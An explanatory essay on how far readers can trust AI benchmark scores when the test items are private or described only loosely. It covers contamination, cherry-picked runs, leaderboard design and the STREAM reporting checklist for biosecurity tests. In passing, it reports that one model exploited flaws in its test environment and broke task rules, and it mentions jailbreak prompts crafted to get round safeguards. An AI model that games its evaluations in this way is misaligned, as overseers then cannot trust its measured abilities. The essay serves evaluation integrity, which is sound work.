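# Trust and verification for private or loosely described AI evaluation sets

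## What are private and loosely described AI tests, and what must a reader take on trust?

An AI evaluation measures how well an AI model does on a set of tasks, and the score is usually a percentage. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, researchers use them to compare models, and safety evaluators use them to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Anyone can download the tasks in the classic tests, but the owners of many newer tests keep the tasks secret, describe them in a line or two, or publish other tasks in their place. A reader who sees only the score must then take on trust several things about the test that only its owner, and sometimes the model's developer, can know.

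### From one question to a published percentage

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) defines a benchmark as a set of samples together with a protocol that turns a model's performance on them into a score. An evaluation set is the collection of tasks with its answers or scoring rules, and each task is an item. A test also needs a rule for deciding whether a response matches the answer, and a summary score. The tester must choose the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget used to draw out the model's best performance.

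*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual memory from Google, is open, so an outsider can follow an item from question to grade. One of its 1,000 published questions asks for the longitude of Lilongwe in decimal format. The answer key gives 33.7738 and accepts anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022. The tester sends the question to a model without web search. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares the reply with the key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply of 33.79 would count as correct, 34.2 as incorrect, and "I don't know" as not attempted.

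The marks then become percentages, and with 1,000 questions in the test, the Lilongwe question is worth a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9% of the questions and got 55.3% of the full 1,000 right, which is 55.9% of those it attempted. The headline figure, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the last two percentages: 2 × 55.3 × 55.9 / (55.3 + 55.9) = 55.6.

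How the summary score treats unanswered questions matters a good deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions. It answered 54.1% of those correctly, nearly Gemini's rate, but only 19.2% of the whole set, and its F1 was 28.3. By December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) was reporting plain accuracy on the test, with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 2.5 Pro figure is eight questions below the accuracy that Haas and colleagues had measured, which ordinary variation between runs might explain.

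The way a model is prompted and the tools it is given can change the result more than any of this. Haas and colleagues found that models score almost perfectly with tools switched on, which makes the questions a poor test of memory. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI tells models that this is a guessing game and that wrong answers carry no penalty. A model that often declines to answer, such as Claude Opus 4, might well score differently under that instruction.

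*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) divides all these parts into content and design. Content is the items, the answers and the scoring rules, including the arithmetic that combines many marks into one number. Design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The Lilongwe question and its accepted range are content. The statement that SimpleQA Verified measures facts stored in the model, and the reasons for believing it, are design. An owner can publish one and hide the other. The publisher of the SAT, the American college admissions test, keeps live questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Truong and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for AI.

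### Three ways of not showing the tasks

The simplest case is a private set, an evaluation set whose items the owner withholds. One example is M-GATE, a test of grammar and translation in 30 languages. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) describe in *M-GATE* how professional linguists wrote and checked the sentences, how a panel of three AI models judged the translations, and how closely the panel agreed with human annotators. They withhold the test sentences but release a few examples that are not in the test. A reader can assess the design without seeing the test's content.

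A loosely described test gives readers less information. Scale AI, which sells training data and model evaluations, runs a set of leaderboards called SEAL. Truong and colleagues class SEAL's broad task categories as public and the specifics as hidden. Some scores are described even less. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it distrusted its own measurement and relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR did not name those benchmarks, so readers cannot tell what the models had to do.

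Substitute tasks are tasks that a test's owner uses or publishes in place of the originals, saying that they measure the same ability at the same difficulty. ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation behind the ARC-AGI series of abstract puzzles, publishes some puzzles and tests leading models on hidden ones. It says the public and hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 are closely calibrated in difficulty, and it accepts a newly submitted score only if the results on the two sets differ by no more than 3 percentage points.

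For the newer ARC-AGI-3, the tolerance is 15 points because, according to the foundation's testing policy, the public puzzles are harder than the hidden ones it uses for commercial models. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the hidden puzzles as significantly harder than the public ones. Both statements could be true, since the report covers all the hidden puzzles and the policy covers only some of them, but outsiders cannot check. According to the report, the public puzzles also deliberately leave out some of the mechanics in the hidden ones, so they show the format but are not a fair sample.

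One test can combine all of these. A developer might report a score on an internal biology test, describe the test in one sentence, and include a sample question written for the report.

### Why owners withhold tasks

The usual reason for keeping a test private is contamination, the exposure of a model to test items during training, which can raise its score without raising its ability. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) defines contamination as covering the whole test, a part of it, or a derivative such as a translation. Truong and colleagues describe a well-known case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none out of ten recent ones.

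*The Price of Thinking* (2026) contains a subtler sign that a model may have memorized answers, in this case to an American mathematics contest called the AIME. Anthropic's Sonnet model answered two problems from the 2025 contest using about 10 tokens (fragments of words) each, too few to include any hidden working. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems at the same positions in the 2026 contest. It looks as if the model recalled the 2025 answers, but the evidence is only two pairs of different problems, and the 2026 ones may have needed more work.

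Another reason to keep a test private is that, in a field such as cybersecurity, it may contain information that could do harm if it leaked, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Rajore and colleagues note that developers also treat their internal tests as a competitive advantage, and that firms often build tests from customers' data, which they cannot share. Even Stanford's HELM, which publishes nearly everything, withholds some medical items to protect patients.

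Burkert and colleagues observe that testers can sometimes detect contamination but can never undo it, so an owner whose test items leak also has to pay for new ones. For M-GATE, that would mean paying linguists again to write items in each language, check one another's work and pick out the hardest sentences.

### Testing a company's model shows the company the test

A test kept secret from the public can still be visible to the developer of the model being tested. Most leading models run only on computers belonging to their developer or a cloud partner, and testers reach them through an API, a connection that carries each prompt to the model and returns the reply. The company operating the model can therefore normally read and record every question. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey of research papers which found that 42% of the papers may have leaked test data to OpenAI's models in this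 way, about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. "Leaked" here means that researchers sent the items under terms that did not rule out their use in improving the models, not that OpenAI is known to have trained on them.

ARC Prize accounts for this exposure. It calls the puzzles it sends to companies "semi-private", requires those companies to agree to keep no data, and reserves a more tightly guarded set for its own competition.

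Such agreements depend on the companies' policies. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy required prompts to its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to be kept for at least 30 days, with no zero-retention option. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reported that, under the replacement policy, the records go into cloud storage that the customer controls. A promise to keep nothing only limits what happens after the company receives a prompt, which still arrives in readable form unless the parties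 use special hardware or cryptography.

### The seven claims

A score on a test that readers cannot see means what its publisher says only if seven claims are true. Readers can check some of these claims if the test's owner publishes the items, answers and scoring code, but they must still take the rest on trust.

| | Claim | Can anyone check it on an open test? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner fixed the items before the run. | Partly, from dated public copies |
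| 2 | The items measure what the test's name says. | Yes, though it takes judgement |
| 3 | The answers are right. | Yes |
| 4 | The developer had not seen the items or trained on them. | No |
| 5 | The evaluator ran the stated model under the stated conditions. | Partly, by repeating the run |
| 6 | Nobody left out unfavourable runs. | No |
| 7 | The evaluator computed the score correctly. | Yes, if the model's outputs are public too |

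Haas and colleagues could build their test only because OpenAI had published the 4,326 questions in its predecessor, SimpleQA. They found that 119 of these were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, an odd emphasis for a general test of factual knowledge. Late in the filtering, they dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions because the wording was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. Readers who saw only a model's percentage score could not have found either problem.

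A test's name can also mislead even when all its answers are correct. Burkert and colleagues found that models that translate competently often score close to chance at spotting grammatical errors, so two tests of "multilingual ability" could give very different results for the same model.

Publishing a test's items and the model's outputs lets other people redo the marking, which matters because marking choices can change the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4 when Haas and colleagues added accepted ranges to the numeric answers. The effect was far larger when METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is roughly the length of software task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs. The model exploited flaws in the test environment or broke the rules of the task more often than any public model METR had tested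 with the same software. Counting those attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. If it had published only one, a reader without the outputs could not have guessed the others.

Making a test public does less to show that nobody chose the items after seeing the results. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the ARC puzzles, found that systems whose makers tested them on fewer than 100 puzzles averaged 65.6%, while those tested on 100 or more averaged 38.8%. The survey attributes the gap partly to the selection of tasks and partly to chance. The two groups contain different systems, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of cherry-picking. But when the list of puzzles is public, a reader can at least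 see that someone used only a subset.

Repeating a run is a fair test of the stated conditions if the publisher describes them fully. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on the same hidden puzzles was 62.7% with a minimal interface and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between steps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an increase from similar settings on an earlier model.

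It is harder to establish which model answered. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could swap versions between an outside test and commercial release. Substitution can also happen in normal operation. Anthropic's safety filters stopped some prompts from reaching Fable 5, and in some set-ups an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18% for Fable 5 when the older model answered the blocked prompts and 55.56% when refusals were counted as failures.

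Even when all of a test's material is published, readers cannot see runs that somebody chose not to report. Truong and colleagues cite reporting that Meta tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous replies, and published only the strongest. Repeating the test might show that a score is unusually high, but not how many attempts came before it.

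When test items are published, the claim that a model was not trained on them is harder to believe, because its developer can obtain them as easily as anyone else, and few developers release enough of their training data for outsiders to search it. Keeping the items private is meant to make that claim credible, but readers then cannot check for themselves whether the answers are correct, whether the marking is sound, or whether the test measures what its name suggests.

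## How well does hiding the tasks protect a score?

Owners hide test items mainly so that developers cannot train on them, by accident or on purpose. How much this helps readers depends on how much such training raises scores and whether a score can be wrong for reasons that secrecy doesn't address.

### How much contamination inflates a score

Researchers can measure the effect by contaminating models on purpose. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this with MATH, a public set of 5,000 competition problems that a model must solve by writing out an answer. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test. They trained a separate model for each combination of copy count and model size, using five sizes from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during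 training).

Models trained on up to ten copies of the test did about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text.

The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Either way, scores fell to the near-zero level of the uncontaminated models, so the models had memorized solutions without gaining mathematical skill. Their recall was also easily disrupted by randomness in word choice. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models trained on ten copies or fewer. An owner who suspects a high score on a private set could try altering the problems and raising the temperature.

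Training on a single copy barely changed the models' scores. But if the researchers' extrapolation holds, almost all of these models predicted the official solutions better than an uncontaminated model could with unlimited computing power.

Commercial models are far larger and can solve many such problems without having seen them, so it is hard to tell from this experiment how many copies would raise their scores, or by how much. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but that further training on fresh text diluted the effect. Both findings matter for a leading model, which is very large and trained on an enormous amount of text.

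Another approach is to compare public and hidden items from the same test. *GIM* (2026) describes a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, with 615 public and 205 private items. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two parts correlated at about 0.97. The median gap between them was 0.13, on a scale where the strongest configuration scored 1.63. These results give no sign that models had memorized the public items. But the test was new, so its public items had probably had little time to enter training data. Repeating the comparison a year or two later would be more informative.

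Contamination can have no effect on a score or account for nearly all of it, and a reader outside the company usually cannot tell which.

### The case for private content and public design

Truong and colleagues, who recommend hiding a test's content and publishing its design, give another reason for secrecy. They treat testing as a game in which the owner sets the test and the developer then decides where to focus its effort. A developer that knows exactly what earns points may work on little else. Several models from economics and computer science suggest that some uncertainty can prevent this.

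Suppose a test combines marks for coding and mathematics. If the owner announces that coding counts for 80%, the developer has good reason to work mostly on coding. If the owner announces only that one of the two subjects, picked at random, will count for 80%, a cautious developer has to work on both. The economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer showed that such a scheme can beat the best openly announced weighting when the developer dislikes risk and knows better than the owner which subject it finds easier.

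Braverman and Garg studied people who change their own details to get past an automated classifier. They found that the classifier needs some randomness to best balance accuracy against the effort people spend on these changes. Truong and colleagues suggest that a hidden test set that keeps changing would supply this randomness in AI testing, because the same model could get a different score if tested again.

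An owner can also leave a rule undecided, for instance by announcing that a safety grade will depend on a threshold but setting the threshold later. This differs from hiding an existing threshold, which a developer can try to guess. Bernheim and Whinston showed that when a contract cannot cover everything that matters, leaving other terms open as well is often best.

Secrecy can also backfire in these models. Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding a classifier's rule can make it less accurate when its owner does not know what other people believe the rule to be. Bechavod and colleagues studied groups that pool what they learn from their results. Some groups can work out more of a hidden rule than others, so secrecy may favour well-connected people. All of this work concerns contracts or classifiers, so it applies to AI benchmarks only by analogy. It shows that hiding a test can improve a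 developer's incentives under certain assumptions, but nobody has tested those assumptions on AI developers.

Publishing a test's specification helps readers judge the second of the seven claims, that the items measure what the test is named for. A test sold as a measure of general intelligence may consist mostly of coding or factual recall, and a reader who sees neither the items nor the specification can't tell. While the items stay private, though, readers still can't check whether they follow the specification.

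### Two precedents: the SAT and NIST's face recognition tests

The College Board, which runs the SAT, protects its live questions with supervised exam rooms and rules against disclosure. It also publishes comparisons of scores with college grades for separate demographic groups, and specialists monitor how individual questions perform. The grades make this evidence convincing because they come later, from people with no stake in the test. An AI test would need similar evidence, such as a record of how well the models later did a real job.

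AI evaluation questions are harder to keep secret than SAT questions. Truong and colleagues point out that a student remembers only a few questions and is unlikely to spread them widely, whereas an AI company can record them all.

The face recognition tests run by NIST, the US government's standards agency, are a closer parallel because they test software. Vendors submit their algorithms, and NIST, which has no product to sell, runs all of them on the same hidden data under the same conditions. It often keeps the data secret even after the test ends. It publishes its protocols and each algorithm's error rates, and in 2019 it reported how errors varied with race, age and sex. Truong and colleagues rate the design as only moderately public, because outsiders see little of the specific tasks, but they rate trust in the organization as high.

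The arrangement also works because the vendor sends its software to the tester, so the tester need not send the test to the vendor. This reason matters more for AI, because testers of most leading models have to send their questions to the vendor unless the parties use something like a secure enclave.

### The case for full openness and the case for full secrecy

Some researchers would publish the entire test. They argue that any hidden part may conceal bias and gives an advantage to whoever has inside access. They would address contamination by continually adding new items.

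Openness helps people find mistakes in a test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examines how well individual questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, separate strong models from weak ones. On one question, success closely tracked performance on the whole test, with a discrimination score of 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. On two others, the score was near zero or negative because some models that did well overall got them wrong. Such a question may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key, but nobody can spot it from a total score.

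Marking software can be wrong too. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran MATH's official solutions through a popular open-source marking tool, the solutions scored only about 70%. They could find the bug because both the solutions and the code were public, and they worked with the developers to fix it.

Some people would disclose nothing about a test. They argue that large models can memorize almost anything, that every published detail helps developers game the test, and that an accurate measurement matters more than letting others repeat it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) cites an assessment that found most public benchmarks have almost no useful lifespan. By contrast, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the risks of relying on evaluators that hide some or all of their process, such as Scale AI with its private leaderboards.

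One large study casts doubt on whether secrecy protects a test. Both sides assume that it does, but disagree about whether the protection is worth the drawbacks.

### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-only benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest level that any model has reached. To measure this, they took the best score on each benchmark, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and estimated the standard error (SE) of the difference, meaning its likely size from chance alone. The saturation index is then

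exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²).

The index is close to 1 when the top five scores lie within the noise and close to 0 when they are well apart. On MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The estimated standard error was 3.38 points, so the ratio of the gap to the error was 0.30 and the index was 0.92.

That standard error is unusually large because Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*, to stop very big benchmarks from dominating the results. The 500 problems therefore counted as about 22. With all 500 counted, the standard error would be 0.72 points and the index 0.14, which is in the study's "low" band. When the researchers counted every item in all the benchmarks, the new ranking was similar to the original (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The ranking is therefore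 more reliable than the headline count, in which 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more.

The researchers found no statistically meaningful difference in how fast public and private benchmarks saturate, though they had expected public ones to saturate faster. They advised benchmark owners not to rely on private test sets alone as a long-term defence.

However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been among the 29 saturated ones, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for significance, because it would occur by chance about 6% of the time if secrecy made no difference (31/60 × 30/59 × 29/58 × 28/57 = 0.065). The researchers compared the index values themselves, which is more sensitive than counting saturated benchmarks, but with four cases they could still detect only a very large difference. The study found no evidence that private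 test data slows saturation, which is much weaker than evidence that it doesn't.

A private test can also saturate without any of its scores being inflated. The top models may have similar scores because they have all mastered the test, or because it has too few items to separate them. LiveBench, whose owners update it regularly to avoid contamination, had a saturation index of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79%.

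In the study by Akhtar and colleagues, benchmarks with more items separated the top models better. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed test, even without seeing its items. Their data cannot show whether this explains the trend, but there is direct evidence that such adaptation can raise scores.

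### What secrecy cannot stop

A developer can evidently raise a model's score a long way by training it on the right sort of question. Chatbot Arena scores models by users' votes, and the users also write the prompts, so there is no fixed list of questions to leak. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on varying amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a separate test of similar prompts. As the Arena share of the training mixture rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models improved little on other kinds of task.

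Companies with models on the Arena also collect its prompts through their own APIs, and those that enter more versions collect more. Cohere, where several of the researchers worked, collected 5.9% of the prompts when it had one version entered and 19.4% when it had three.

Selective publication is a different problem because it requires no knowledge of the questions. According to Singh and colleagues, the Arena let a few companies, including Meta, test many versions privately and publish only the best. Besides Meta's 27 versions, they counted 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, as Cohere competes with these companies on the Arena.

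Picking the best of many versions can inflate a score even when the test items are hidden. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 50%, on 500 hidden items. Luck moves each measured score up or down, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.24 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the developer can expect its best version to score about 54.5%, which is 4.5 points too high.

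No version was exposed to a question in advance, every answer is marked correctly, and the published score is a real result. Sealing the exam before the first run would not change the score. Only the sixth of the seven claims, that nobody left out unfavourable runs, is false.

Real versions of one model would share some of their chance error, since they face the same items and have much of their training in common. Picking the top scorer inflates the score only through the error they do not share. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the excess would halve to about 2.2 points. Versions also differ in real ability, so the top scorer may well be the best, but its score will still tend to overstate its ability.

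Singh and colleagues tested this on the Arena by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site's organizers. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the gap is consistent with chance, but a company allowed to drop the lower score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The researchers' simulations also show a benefit, but its size is unclear because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

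Running the same model several times can give a developer different scores to choose from. On M-GATE's grammar task, Burkert and colleagues ran each model three times at its default temperature. Within a single language, the accuracy of the best and worst runs typically differed by 22 percentage points, about double what they expected from chance on 100 items. They use a nearly deterministic setting for their headline scores and report each model's worst runs separately.

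Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. In the 500-item example, choosing the best of three would still add about 1.9 points to the score. Publishing all the scores helps more, because readers can see the spread and discount the top result.

### A scoreboard that reveals less

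Repeated testing can also make a hidden test less reliable, because each score reveals a little about the answers. On a test of yes-or-no questions, a competitor who had never seen the questions could submit many sets of random answers, keep the sets that scored above 50%, and take a majority vote among them on each question. The combined answers would score well above 50% on that test.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a scoreboard designed to limit this. It keeps each team's best score so far, shows a new one only if the latest submission beats it by a set margin, and rounds the scores it shows. With a margin of one point and rounding to whole points, a team on 70% that submits a model scoring 70.6% still sees 70%, while a model scoring 71.8% appears as 72%. The majority-vote trick depends on spotting small lucky gains, which this scoreboard hides.

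Blum and Hardt proved that their scoreboard stays accurate even when teams adapt each submission to the feedback on earlier ones. It also performed well on real submissions from a machine-learning competition on Kaggle.

The method needs more test items if one competitor can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives the number for yes-or-no questions as roughly proportional to *M*/ε³, where *M* is the number of accounts and ε is the largest error the organizer will accept. Ten accounts require ten times as many items as one, and halving the error requires eight times as many. These increases add a lot of work when experts write each item by hand.

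The Ladder also controls only the feedback that a test's owner gives out, so it offers no protection when a developer runs the test itself or records the questions as they arrive. On a 500-item test, the margin would have to be several points wide to filter out lucky gains across 27 tries, and it would then hide real improvements of the same size.

### What owners publish and withhold in practice

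M-GATE comes close to the arrangement that Truong and colleagues recommend. Burkert and colleagues publish their method, exact prompts, marking rubric and a leaderboard of results. They withhold the sentences used for scoring, along with the intended meanings and scoring notes for the translations. As examples, they release ten to twenty grammar sentences per language and some translation items, all of which they wrote but never used for scoring.

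Such samples may be a poor guide to difficulty. The live grammar sentences are the hardest the linguists could find, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores only 0.36 on them, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on a sample of sentences that the linguists had checked but not selected for difficulty. If the published examples are more like these easier sentences, readers will think the test is easier than it is.

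M-GATE also carries a known risk that its sentences will be used for training. Some companies offer no terms that rule out training on the prompts they receive, so they get the sentences under their standard terms. Burkert and colleagues do not replace the sentences, so the exposure grows over time. Truong and colleagues argue that hiding items is not enough unless the owner also rotates them, generates new ones or limits how often models are exposed to them.

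One good defence in M-GATE is that the answers never leave the owner. A company that kept every grammar sentence would know that half contain errors, but would need expert linguists to work out which half. Such a leak would be much less useful than one that included the answers.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has a jailbreak benchmark that measures how often a model gives a harmful reply to attack prompts, which are crafted to get round its safeguards. Across eight models, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on plain prompts to 18.65% on the attack prompts. Publishing the attack prompts would help people misuse models, and would also let developers train their models to resist those particular prompts.

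Maple and colleagues publish an overall grade for each model and the change in its safety under attack. They also publish the marking rubric, the rules for what counts as a violation, and the measured error rate of the AI judges. They withhold the specific attacks, the finished attack prompts, the code, the names of the judge models, the judges' instructions, and the rules for combining the judges' verdicts. An outsider can therefore assess the design in some detail but cannot recompute a score, even with all of the tested model's replies.

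Maple and colleagues also withheld each model's results for each type of harm, such as weapons or child sexual exploitation, because they could not yet calculate proper margins of error and the judges' error rate was still above target. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that such results would be valuable to organizations in their field. MLCommons stated the rule for withholding results and applied it to all eight models, unlike a company that drops its weaker scores.

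MLCommons keeps the full records for authorized auditors and researchers to inspect under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues describe only one such inspection, a review of the attack code by one of the consortium's own members, which falls short of an independent audit.

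## How can a reviewer judge a test described only in outline?

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a model report, also called a system card, describing its safety tests and their results. Some of the most important tests, such as those for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, are private and get only a few sentences each. A reviewer has to judge from those sentences how strong a conclusion the score supports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a checklist for this.

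### What STREAM requires

STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria in six categories that applies to benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse. Its makers, who include staff of METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, consulted 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

| Category | Criteria | What the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would show an ability to be present or absent, and an example item |
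| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of items, who wrote the answer key, how the graders worked and how well they agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well people did and under what conditions, or why there is no such comparison |
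| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. Three apply only when people grade the answers, and three only when a model does. Another three apply only when the company compares the tested model with people, and two only when it doesn't. That normally leaves at most 23, or 19 for a multiple-choice test with no human comparison.

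For each criterion, a report earns one point, half a point or nothing. Half a point requires everything on a minimum list, and a full point also requires all or most of a longer list. For elicitation, the report must at least name the methods used to prompt the model and sample its answers, and the tools the model had. Full credit also requires details such as how the tester developed the prompts, the limits on time and tokens, and the temperature. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full credit on every criterion.

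The information has to be in the company's report. If experts' scores appear in the benchmark's own paper but not in that report, the company gets no credit for them.

If material is dangerous, a company may black out parts of an example item as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. It may also withhold other sensitive details without losing credit if it confirms in the report that it gave those specific details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body makes a statement about them.

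STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A company that reports very poor agreement between its graders meets the agreement criterion as fully as one that reports excellent agreement. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the grades directly to judge whether a model is safe. A high grade means a reviewer has enough information to find any flaws.

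The checklist also has gaps. Most of its criteria address four of the seven claims, which cover what the items measure, the answer key, the test conditions and the scoring. No criterion covers whether the items were in the model's training data or when the owner finalized them. The checklist requires a company to report how many runs are behind a published score, but not how many runs it left out.

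### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of the time. The companies published them before STREAM appeared, so a low grade shows what information readers lacked, not that a company broke a rule it had accepted.

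For most tests, two of the three researchers graded every criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. For the Gemini report, only one researcher made the first assessment. All three had helped write STREAM, and they accept that others could reasonably grade some items differently.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. On their best-documented tests, Anthropic met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. A report combining the best treatment of each criterion from all three companies would have at least partly met 16 of 23 and fully met 8.

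The companies could have improved their reporting a good deal by copying one another. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a SecureBio test on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its scores but no human comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these: an example question, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not say what combination of results would have changed its overall judgement. Companies may have had reasons to omit some of this information, since elicitation details could help attackers or competitors. Danger is a weaker reason for omitting an example question, because OpenAI had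 published a redacted one in a 2024 study of biological threats.

### Thirty-three questions about bioweapons

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report includes a private test called "Bioweapons knowledge questions", which Reed and colleagues attribute to the consultancy Deloitte. A reader learns that it has 33 questions, which test knowledge of biological weapons and of specific steps in turning an agent into a weapon.

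A reviewer can use the number of questions to estimate a score's margin of error. With 33 questions, each is worth about 3 percentage points. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 33), or 8.7 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 17 points either way. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore very little evidence that one is better.

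The description of the content is much less useful. According to Reed and colleagues, readers cannot tell whether the model had to retrieve facts or to reason and plan, whether the questions were open-ended or had precise answers, or whether a good answer was a summary or a detailed technical account. These differences determine what a high score would mean. A perfect score on questions about facts that anyone can look up would mean the model adds little to a search engine, but the same score would be alarming if the questions were about why a difficult procedure failed and how to fix it.

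One redacted question could give a reviewer most of what they need to judge the test. McCaslin and colleagues blacked out the pathogen, the genes and nearly the whole answer in an imaginary example. A reader can still see that the question requires a long written protocol with four required parts and is of middling difficulty (54th percentile for the test). The percentile matters because a test's owner can choose an easy or a hard example, as the gap between M-GATE's selected and unselected sentences showed. To earn full credit under STREAM, a company must tell readers whether its example is representative.

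Publishing an example question also carries some risk of contamination, but Reed and colleagues argue that one question reveals far less than a whole test. The owner of a 33-question set could stop counting the published question and lose 3% of the test.

### One virology test, two answer formats

OpenAI described the VCT more fully in its o3 report, but readers could still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggests that the newer model was no better at virology. It also said it had used multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each.

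SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must pick out every correct answer without being told how many there are. When SecureBio tested both models this way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Guessing explains part of the difference between the formats. On a question with five options, a random guess is right one time in five if only one option is correct. If any combination of one or more options could be correct, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible answers, and a guess is right one time in 31. A model can also score higher in the easier format by ruling out weak options. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been too saturated to show the newer model's advantage. Differences in the questions may also have contributed, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test with a slightly different set.

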